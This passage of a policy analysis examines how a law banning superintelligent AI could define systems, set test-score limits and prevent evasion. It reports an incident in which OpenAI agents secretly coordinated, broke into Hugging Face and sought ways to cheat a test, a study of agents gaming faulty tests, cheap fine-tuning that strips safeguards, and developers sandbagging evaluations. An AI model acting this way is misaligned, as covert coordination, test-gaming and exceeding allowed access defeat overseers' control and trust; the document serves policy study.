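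Several objections come from a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium in January 2026, before the bill existed (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, and Lord Stevenson did not want the government to suppress inquiry. Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued that restrictions work only if everyone follows them, that superintelligence is easier to hide than a nuclear programme, and that a one-sided moratorium would help North Korea or al-Qaeda develop it first.

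Markham's objection applies with more force to a national law. The draft would oblige ministers to seek a treaty, but the British ban would start whether or not any other country agreed. It would not cover work done wholly abroad, so a company could avoid it by moving its training to another country. Moving only the chips might not be enough. If staff in London planned and approved a training run in an American data centre, a court could find that a substantial part of the "organisational steps" took place in Britain. Sobel could reply that a system dangerous to the country that hosts it is not worth racing to build, but Britain would still be exposed to one built elsewhere.

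Lord Hunt, who opened the debate, offered a British precedent for early legislation. In the 1980s the Warnock committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments on human embryos, at a time when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. The example supports setting a limit before the technology arrives. But section 3 lacks a limit this easy to measure, since a laboratory has no equivalent of counting days to tell how close a model is to defeating the police.

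### The six systems under the bill

In the table, we assume that the Home Secretary has specified the four required skills. All six systems count as AI systems because each has a trained component whose behaviour nobody fully specified.

| Test system | ASI system | Has a precursor skill |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | No | No |
| Driverless car | No | No |
| Leading model without tools | Depends on a forecast of what it could do to the state | Probably, if a person following its instructions could complete the task |
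| Same model as an agent | Depends on the same forecast, but with a stronger case | Very probably |
| Team of a thousand copies | Depends on the same forecast, and on whether the team is one system | Probably |
| Power-grid controller | Probably not | No |

The word "independently" excludes the protein-structure predictor, which the American bill's "uplift" wording might cover. To be covered by the British draft, the predictor would have to design or produce a weapon itself, but it only returns a protein's shape. The driverless car can hurt people, but the relevant skill is developing such vehicles, which the car does not do.

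A failure of the grid controller could black out a region and hamper the police. The proof makes that unlikely as long as the engineers described the grid accurately. The controller also has no way to get around the authorities except by cutting off their electricity, so a court would probably not call it superintelligent.

The three general systems would not become illegal just because they had precursor skills. A company may keep and sell a model that is good at hacking, unless the model is an ASI system or a minister issues an emergency direction. Such a direction can restrict a system for up to six months at a time, even if nobody has broken the law. However, the company may not deliberately make the model materially better at hacking.

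That rule covers scaffolding as well as training, because section 7 refers to "activities" of any kind. If engineers reorganise the thousand copies so that the team breaks into networks more often, they may commit an offence without changing any parameters or using much compute. Neither the training-compute thresholds nor MIRI's cap would cover that change. But the prosecution would have to show that the engineers had improved a capability of "an AI system", and the draft doesn't specify whether a thousand copies working together are one system or a thousand.

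## Limits set by test scores

The British draft would punish a "material improvement" in a dangerous skill without saying how large the improvement must be. A limit on a test score would supply a number that, unlike a compute threshold, describes the model itself. OpenAI proposed limits of this kind on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman. The paper asks AI laboratories to agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A laboratory would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

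Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the post, calls the plan a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". This criticism is fair for now because nobody has set a number, though a limit that moves only after a laboratory has proved its safeguards would still be a limit.

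### How perplexity works

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, learning to predict a very large body of data.

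Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a long text, the tester averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities. With N tokens and probabilities p₁ to p_N, the average loss is

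L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and the perplexity is e^L. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2.0, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.60 gives 1.82. Better models have lower scores, so a legal limit would be a floor that the loss may not fall below.

OpenAI published the loss itself, also called log-perplexity. The loss figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

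| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

The scores of GPT-3.5 and a model capable of new mathematics differ by only 0.23, so drafters would have to choose a limit's second decimal place with care, and they would have little evidence to guide them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. A floor of 0.70 would therefore be a gamble, like MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

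However, better training methods would weaken the floor less than MIRI's cap, because a developer that needed less compute would still have to stop at the same loss. Developers can also forecast the loss from smaller runs and measure it during training, so they would know when to stop.

### What a fair comparison requires

Two models' losses are comparable only if testers use the same text, and neither model should have been trained on it. OpenAI measured loss on a small set of its own code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Anthropic uses different data and units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves. A regulator would therefore need its own test text to compare models' losses.

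It would also have to keep the text secret, because developers subject to a floor on the loss would want to do badly. If they knew that the text was, say, computer code in one language, they could leave that language out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. With most tests, the worry is instead that developers will train on the questions to get high marks.

Differences in training data make scores hard to compare even when everyone is honest. A model that has read a great deal of code will predict code well, whatever else it can do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, treat it as obvious that loss on one fixed text cannot rank models trained on different data. In their small experiments, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 between 2019 and 2025, and better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Ivanov's results in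 *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026) are somewhat reassuring. He tested 19 models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, and the choice of text made little difference to the main result.

A statute would also have to measure loss in a unit that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens, such as loss per character. Suppose one model splits a text of 1,200 characters into 300 tokens and has an average loss of 0.69 per token, while another splits it into 240 tokens and has an average loss of 0.80. The second model predicts the text better, because its total loss is 192, against 207 for the first, even though its average per token is higher. Dividing each total by the number of characters ranks the models correctly.

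Even then, developers could raise the loss artificially. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any word containing one, so its loss is infinite, though it could be as capable as any other model. A subtler method is to exaggerate the differences between a model's probabilities. The model's first choice of token would stay the same, but its loss would rise because the formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An inspector with the weights could undo this change if they thought to look for it.

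### How soon a laboratory would reach the floor

Cotra and Denain, who work at the nonprofit evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A laboratory would need more than three years to reduce its loss from 0.76 to 0.69 at the earlier rate, but only five to six months at the later one. That is less time than most governments take to reach an agreement.

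It is unclear whether the later rate will last. gw attributes the acceleration to delayed research arriving all at once. He notes that the bend coincides with a model code-named Spud, which Brockman described in much the same way. If that is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text.

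### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

The most serious limit is that pretraining loss measures only what happens in pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks such as coding problems and the training program rewards success. This can make the model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models alongside their scores on an index of general capability.

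| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A floor of 0.90 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. OpenAI's graph supports Kaplan here. thezvi sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training.

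Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. The last drawback is that a floor would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's post also warns that laboratories could spend the waiting time looking for better training methods, then move quickly once the limit loosened.

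Ivanov's data allow a rough estimate of how much a floor would slow progress. Among models with published weights, frontier scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 13.3 points a year. For a given loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%). A floor might therefore halve the speed of progress at best. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, and a floor would encourage more work on later training. Halving the speed could greatly help someone who wants time for safety research, but it would not amount to a ban, because permitted models would keep getting stronger without ever crossing the line.

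The two companies are closer than this exchange suggests. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Pachocki wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so Kaplan's argument counts against a limit based on perplexity alone, which Pachocki did not propose. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. But a limit that depends mostly on measurements other than perplexity loses the simplicity that made perplexity attractive.

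### Tests of dangerous tasks

Some developers already tie their safety rules to tests of particular dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which a developer names in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. Evaluators can ask some novices to simulate the main steps of an attack with the model and others to do so without it, then compare their success rates. Applying the American bill's term "uplift" requires this kind of comparison.

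AI models can reach a pass mark with little warning, as a recent hacking test shows. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Experts had spent five months building the network and expected it to hold for some time, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026).

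If a treaty had banned any model that broke into Zero Energy in more than half its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed with a score of zero, and its successors would have failed with scores near the top of the scale. Regulators would have learned of the ability only after OpenAI had built a model that had it.

Jumps like this are likely whenever a task has many steps and testers record only the final result. If an attack has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds in about 1% of runs. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36%, and at 99% in 82%, so steady improvement on each step can look like a sudden jump in the final result. Testers would get more warning if they recorded how far each attempt went or used a series of increasingly difficult networks. They would also need more runs, because a model with a true success rate of 22% still has a 5% chance of failing 12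 times in a row.

For the test, the institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 is right that the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company.

For a ban on building models, testing with the safeguards switched off is the right choice, since a thief who copied the weights could try to remove them. The absence of defenders is harder to judge, because some real networks have nobody watching and others have a large team. The setup error matters most in law, because a developer facing prosecution would say that its model had passed an easier test than the one in the statute, and the regulator would have to run the test again.

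### The length of tasks

METR's "time horizon" is more relevant to a ban on general agents than a network break-in, which tests only one skill, because it measures how much work an agent can do alone. Testers collect tasks, record how long skilled people need for each, and let the agent try them. The time horizon is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best agents had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that figure had been doubling roughly every seven months.

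A statute could set the limit at eight hours, a working day. Going from 50 minutes to eight hours takes about 3.3 doublings, which is 23 months if each doubling takes seven months but only 13 if each takes four. A developer planning a model in 2025 could have made an honest forecast that was wrong by about 10 months.

Task length also partly reflects how much specialized knowledge a task requires. The forum post *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* argues that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, like a web search, while its long ones need specialized knowledge of machine learning. If so, an agent could raise its horizon by learning more about programming, without getting better at staying on course for a long time. This may not matter much for a ban, since both improvements make an agent more capable, but it does matter if a court treats the horizon as a measure of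 autonomy.

The measure gets more expensive as agents improve. If each task takes a skilled person a month, one human attempt at each of 50 tasks requires about 8,000 hours of paid work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A limit set far above current ability might be impossible to test for by the time agents approached it.

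### A line at 86%

The campaign group PauseAI once proposed a threshold of 86% on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects. The newsletter Understanding AI gives models' scores since the test appeared in 2020.

| Model | Year | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 88.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 90.2% |

GPT-4 and the later models in the table were just above the threshold. Raising it would not have helped for long. About 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting their results. A threshold of 92% could not separate a model that barely reaches it from a far stronger one.

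The 86% limit may have gone unenforced rather than become wrong. A government that adopted it in 2023 to stop anything stronger than GPT-4 would have roughly succeeded, and the later scores would not exist. But the limit now covers models that millions of people have used for years, so a legislature that adopted it today would have to ban or exempt them. The test is also too easy to support a higher limit, so the drafters would need a new test.

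### What a low score proves

Elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, affects every score of this kind. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting agents' scores, for example from training compute or release date. Apollo Research's summary gives separate forecasts for low elicitation, where nobody has optimized the agent, and high elicitation, where the agent has better scaffolding, tools and prompts. Under a limit of 80% on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles, OpenAI's o3 would have been legal with its smaller computing budget and illegal with its larger one.

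A statute would have to specify how hard testers must try, including how many weeks they spend, which tools and how much computing power they use, and whether they may fine-tune the model. Under a ban, a developer that tests its own product has a strong incentive not to try very hard. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, so a low score can mislead even a diligent outside tester.

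The law could deal with part of this problem by treating high and low scores differently. A score above the limit shows that a model has the ability, provided the test was sound, but a score below it shows only that these testers did not find the ability with these methods. A regulator could therefore prohibit a model based on a high score, but treat a low score as provisional and test again when better scaffolding appears. Developers would lose the certainty that was the main attraction of using a number.

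### The six systems under a score limit

The table uses three illustrative limits: a loss below 0.80 on OpenAI's text, success in more than half of runs on a network like Zero Energy, and 86% on MMLU. The leading model's loss is assumed to be below 0.80, as OpenAI's newest models' losses are.

| Test system | Loss below 0.80 | Hacking test | MMLU at 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | No score | No score | No score |
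| Driverless car | No score | No score | No score |
| Leading model without tools | Over the limit | Probably over, if testers add tools | Over the limit |
| Same model as an agent | Over the limit | Probably over | Over the limit |
| Team of a thousand copies | Probably within the limit | Depends on whether testers try one copy or the team | Probably over |
| Power-grid controller | No score | No score | No score |

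The three narrow systems cannot take any of the tests, so they stay legal without a definition of generality, as long as the statute exempts systems with no score. A limit on hacking scores could still cover a narrow system, such as the security firm's flaw-finding model, which breaks into networks and does little else.

Loss is a property of the underlying model, so the first limit treats the leading model and the agent alike, as a compute threshold would. The hacking test can distinguish them only if the rules require testing the model as its developer sells it, but anyone could add the tools afterwards.

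The team's result depends on what counts as one attempt. A single copy that breaks into the network once in 200 tries would be far within the limit. If a thousand such copies each tried once, independently, the chance that at least one got in would be more than 99%.

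## Prohibited systems assembled from permitted parts

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI began working together, although the company had set them up to work alone. They were taking an internal hacking test, each with its own task and isolated virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave one another messages, divided up the work and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many were looking for material that would help them cheat on the test. By pooling their discoveries and computing power, they amplified their abilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone".

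OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 used a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI kept for internal research, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

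### Which part was "the system"

A ban that applied to this incident would have to specify what had become illegal. If it applied to models, an inspector would examine the internal model's weights, but those weights don't explain why some agents attacked Hugging Face while others read the message board and refused to take part. A second model was involved, so a ban on the internal model alone would have left part of the group in place.

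A limit on single agents would have missed the attack too, because no agent carried it out alone. Agents also passed work to each other. One agent that was running out of computing budget gave its results to another with the same task and a larger budget. If the law measured each agent separately, the count would start again at every handover.

The group is the best match for what supporters of a ban fear, but nobody designed it. Sun and colleagues define a system partly by the configuration that connects its pieces, and OpenAI's configuration was supposed to keep these agents apart. It would be hard to identify a developer under a law against "developing" a prohibited system. One OpenAI team had seen signs of the messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*,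 cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins described a similar difficulty in existing law, saying that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly.

Companies can also deliberately assemble a dangerous system from parts that are each legal on their own. They can put scaffolding around a permitted model, fine-tune it, or combine many copies of it.

### Scaffolding around an unchanged model

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) was an early attempt to put these gains on one scale. It estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement as each technique. Most of the techniques surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵, but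 its training compute for legal purposes would still be 5 × 10²⁴. Each gain applied to particular tasks, however, so a law could not simply multiply a model's compute by five.

Newer models perform much better with tools. In November 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot published scores for its model Kimi K2 Thinking on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. The model scored 23.9% without tools and 44.9% when it could search the web and run programs. When it made eight attempts at once and combined them, it scored 51.0%. The parameters were the same each time. Part of the gain came from looking things up, which makes the exam a worse measure of reasoning but doesn't make the assembled system less capable.

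Memory also improves an agent's performance. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that automatically clearing old material from an agent's working text improved its results on an internal search test by 29%. Adding files where the agent could keep notes raised the improvement to 39%.

Repeated calls can have a much larger effect on long tasks. A model that gets each step of the 20-step attack right 80% of the time completes the attack in about 1% of runs. If scaffolding makes three independent attempts at each step and a checker can recognize one that worked, the chance of getting past a step rises to 99.2% (1 − 0.2³) and the chance of completing the attack to 85%. The gain is smaller if the attempts tend to fail for the same reason, or if nobody can tell whether a step has worked until the end.

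Scaffolding can also make a model safer. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure during hacking exercises. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. A regulator who tested only the finished product would have seen much less danger than existed inside the company, where the agents ran without those protections.

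### Fine-tuning and the meaning of "easily"

Fine-tuning can cheaply restore an ability that a developer has trained a model not to use. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20.

It is harder to add knowledge that a model never had. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. This improves on earlier safeguards, but that much fine-tuning takes only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens), which a single H100 at 50% utilisation performs in about seven hours. The models could also use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so a search tool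 might undo part of the protection without any fine-tuning.

Moonshot tried a similar approach with hacking, removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so most of the new ability remained. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

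The first wording of the Sanders and Casar bill covered a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" a banned ability. Whether that describes K3.1 Pro depends partly on who modifies it. Until 4 November, only Moonshot could retrain the model freely. Afterwards, anyone with enough chips could try to put the missing material back. Under this wording, a model could become illegal on the day its developer published the weights, even though its parameters had not changed. That result is defensible because publication permanently ends the developer's control over what others do with the model.

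The word's definition also needs a way to measure effort. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and someone fine-tunes it on 300 million tokens of hacking material. This takes 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 100 H100-hours, spread over however many chips are needed to hold the model. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per H100-hour, the computation costs about $250. The amount of computation is far too small to count as a significant modification under the European guidelines' one-third rule. Collecting good data and paying skilled people would cost more, and nobody knows beforehand whether 300 million tokens would be enough.

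A statute could define a change as easy if a competent team could make it within 30 days for less than $100,000, using material that is not secret. An inspector could prove that a change was easy by hiring such a team and watching it succeed. If the team failed, the change could still be easy, because another team might manage it. The $100,000 limit would also cover larger changes every year as computing and methods got cheaper.

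### Combining agents

A combination of models can have an ability that none of them has alone. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a company with two models. The first is a very capable autonomous agent that has no access to dangerous, non-public data on biological weapons. The second is much weaker but knows some of that data. Testing either model alone might find little to worry about, but the two together could pose a serious risk.

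Some evidence of such gains comes from Anthropic, which reported in June 2025 that a team in which Claude Opus 4 directed several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 beat Opus 4 working alone by 90% on an internal research test. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of teamwork from that of more computation. The distinction may not matter for a ban, since a count of training compute includes neither.

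Agents can also behave differently in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to fool the test. In some experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, with labels showing whether the checking program had accepted it.

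Among agents running on one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. An automated reviewer that rejected almost every cheat only partly prevented this, as 34% of agents still cheated after seeing the rejected work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The instructions, rather than the other agents, caused some of this cheating. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that read an empty record and did not receive the sentence. Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported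 the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The experiments measured willingness to break a rule on one kind of task, so they are not evidence that groups gain new skills. They do show that a regulator who licenses agents after testing them individually could badly misjudge how they behave at work. Vaid recommends letting agents see the graded work of others during tests. An inspector could do this with one agent and a prepared record, which takes far fewer resources than running a network of 256. But the inspector would have to think of the right record, and OpenAI's agents influenced one another with messages that no tester had written.

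### Model, system, computing use or company

The law could regulate any of four things. The table shows how each would apply to the July group and to the test system of a thousand copies, assuming a small company runs the copies.

| What the law regulates | OpenAI's July group | A small company's thousand copies |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Judges the two models separately and ignores the group | Judges only the smaller model, which is within most limits |
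| The deployed system | Probably misses it, since OpenAI neither assembled nor released the group | Covers it if the team counts as one system |
| Total computing use | Covers it if the law adds up separate test runs | Covers it above whatever limit the law sets |
| The company | Covers OpenAI | Exempts the company if its spending is low |

Regulating models made more sense when most gains came from larger training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that regulators can track such runs and roughly predict their results. A company can improve its scaffolding without a new data centre or a new model. Regulating deployed systems would cover scaffolding but not systems that a company uses only internally.

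Developers would find it hard to avoid a limit on total computing use by splitting a model into smaller ones. However, the total is the same whether a thousand copies answer unrelated questions from different users or cooperate on a single attack. A low limit would restrict ordinary services, and a high one would miss small, well-organized teams of models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan favour regulating AI companies rather than individual models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Regulators would then not have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. A developer could report regularly on new abilities in any system it was training, storing or running, and disclose major changes between reports. Its duties could also cover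 the risk that employees might sabotage or steal its work, which a rule about models would miss. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a related idea, an industry body whose rules would bind all frontier developers.

A company might try to stay below $1 billion by spreading its spending over several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Judges can disregard the separation between a company and its owners when someone abuses it, and banking regulators look at who controls a group of firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such tricks to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

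Their trigger works less well for dangerous systems behind the frontier. The operator of the thousand copies would be exempt on two separate grounds. A thousand H100s cost about $22 million a year at the same assumed rental price, far below $1 billion, and the sample text counts spending on developing models, not on running them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for risks from systems behind the frontier. They also propose the trigger for regulation, not a ban. A legislature is unlikely to ban a company for spending $1 billion, but it could use that figure to decide which companies have to report, accept inspectors or apply for a licence.

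### "Substantially similar" drugs

Whichever unit the law chooses, someone will try to build a version that falls just outside it. The Sanders and Casar summary would punish attempts to "circumvent" the ban, but doesn't explain what counts as circumvention. American drug law has more experience with the problem. Chemists used to change a banned molecule slightly and sell the result as a legal drug. The statute that the Supreme Court applied in *McFadden v. United States*, the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, tells courts to treat such a drug as a banned one if the seller intends people to consume it and it meets two tests:

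- its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug;
- its effect on the nervous system is substantially similar to or stronger than a listed drug's, or the seller claims or intends that it is.

Disguising a product's purpose does little to get around a ban. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §813*, labeling a product "not for human consumption" is not enough to prove that it isn't meant to be consumed, and courts may consider whether someone made or sold the substance to avoid drug laws.

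*McFadden* concerned a man who supplied "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, to a video store in Virginia. Some labels said "not for human consumption" or listed banned drugs that the product supposedly did not contain. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court gave prosecutors two ways to prove the knowledge the law requires. They can show that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know which substance it was, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. The trial judge had not properly explained this to the jury, so the Court sent the case back. It added that requiring knowledge reduces worries about vague wording, because the law then reaches fewer people.

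Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but was less sure that knowing a drug's identity should be enough. He gave the example of dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, two cough suppressants that people also take recreationally. Only hydrocodone is controlled, and a person could know which drug they had without knowing that. An AI developer could likewise know what its system does without knowing that the law prohibits it.

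The Analogue Act covers new variants, but its scope is uncertain. In *United States v. Makkar* (2015), Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, called the meaning of "substantially similar" an "open question". The trial court had let jurors infer a similar structure from a similar effect. The appeals court threw out the convictions because substances with similar effects do not necessarily have similar structures, as Justia's *United States v. Makkar* (2015) explains. NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, complained in its brief *McFadden v. United States* (2015) that different courts compared molecules in different ways and that scientists had no agreed method. Congress eventually chose a firmer rule for the many variants of fentanyl, permanently banning a class of chemically related substances in a 2025 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently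 Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

An AI law could not copy the similarity test directly. A new drug has to resemble one already on the list, but a ban on general agents is meant to stop anyone from building the first one, so there would be nothing to compare a suspect system with. Comparing structure would also be unreliable. The leading model has the same parameters when it runs as an agent, but what it does is very different. The thousand-copy team might do much the same work as that agent with an entirely different model. An AI clause would have to compare effects, using published tests, and include a knowledge requirement to protect people who acted innocently.

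Another drug case deals with permitted parts. In May 2026 the Tenth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, revived charges against the owners of an online bakery that sold unprocessed poppy seeds. The seeds are legal, but the court held that prosecutors can charge a seller who knows buyers will use them to make a tea containing opioids. The owners had also published recipes for the tea, according to Colorado Lawyer's *United States v. McCarthy* (2026). By the same reasoning, a company could sell ordinary scaffolding but could be charged if it knew a customer was using it to assemble a prohibited team.

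### A sample clause

An anti-evasion clause that borrows from these cases might read:

> (1) AI models, agents and other software are one system if they exchange information and contribute to the same result, whoever owns them and whether or not anyone planned their cooperation. (2) A system is prohibited if it exceeds the limits in the published tests, or would do so after changes that a competent team could make within 30 days for less than $100,000. (3) A person who builds, runs or supplies part of a prohibited system commits an offence if that person knows the facts that make it prohibited. (4) Anyone who runs AI agents must take reasonable steps to detect unplanned cooperation among them, and must stop it on discovery.

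The thousand copies would be one system under paragraph 1, even if they were divided among ten companies, because they pass messages and merge their results. An inspector would test the whole team, so the operator could not rely on the weakness of a single copy. A prosecutor could use the operator's test results to prove knowledge. That gives the operator a reason not to run tests, a problem Ball and Ramakrishnan see in any rule that applies only once a developer has found something dangerous. The clause would also need a duty to test large teams as a whole.

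The July group would also count as a system, since paragraph 1 doesn't require a plan. Its size would depend on which result the prosecutor chose: about 700 agents for the attack on Hugging Face, or about 1,200 for the wider effort to cheat on the test. Agents that read the messages and refused would not be part of it. Paragraph 3 would probably not apply to OpenAI's leaders before they learned what was happening, so the case would depend on paragraph 4. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to run the test without such monitoring.

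Paragraph 1 is deliberately broad. If two companies' purchasing agents arranged a delivery by email, they would form one system, and so would a team of agents and the weather service it consults. This breadth does little harm by itself, because a system is legal unless it exceeds the limits, and the weather service commits no offence if it doesn't know what its forecasts are for.

The second paragraph has a larger drawback because, like Aguirre's wording about what a system "can easily be made" to do, it treats the leading model without tools the same as the agent. Drafters could try to exempt the question-answering model by counting only changes that outsiders can make. The developer would then have to keep the weights secret and stop customers from connecting the model to their own scaffolding, which would rule out most of the ways businesses use it.

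A legal model could also become prohibited within days because a stranger published better scaffolding. The law could give the developer 60 days to withdraw the model before any penalty applied. That would work for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but Moonshot cannot recall the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

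## Defining the verified and narrow systems that stay legal

A ban worded broadly enough to stop evasion will also cover harmless systems, so the wording of its exemptions for verified and narrow systems matters a great deal.

### The three parts of a safety guarantee

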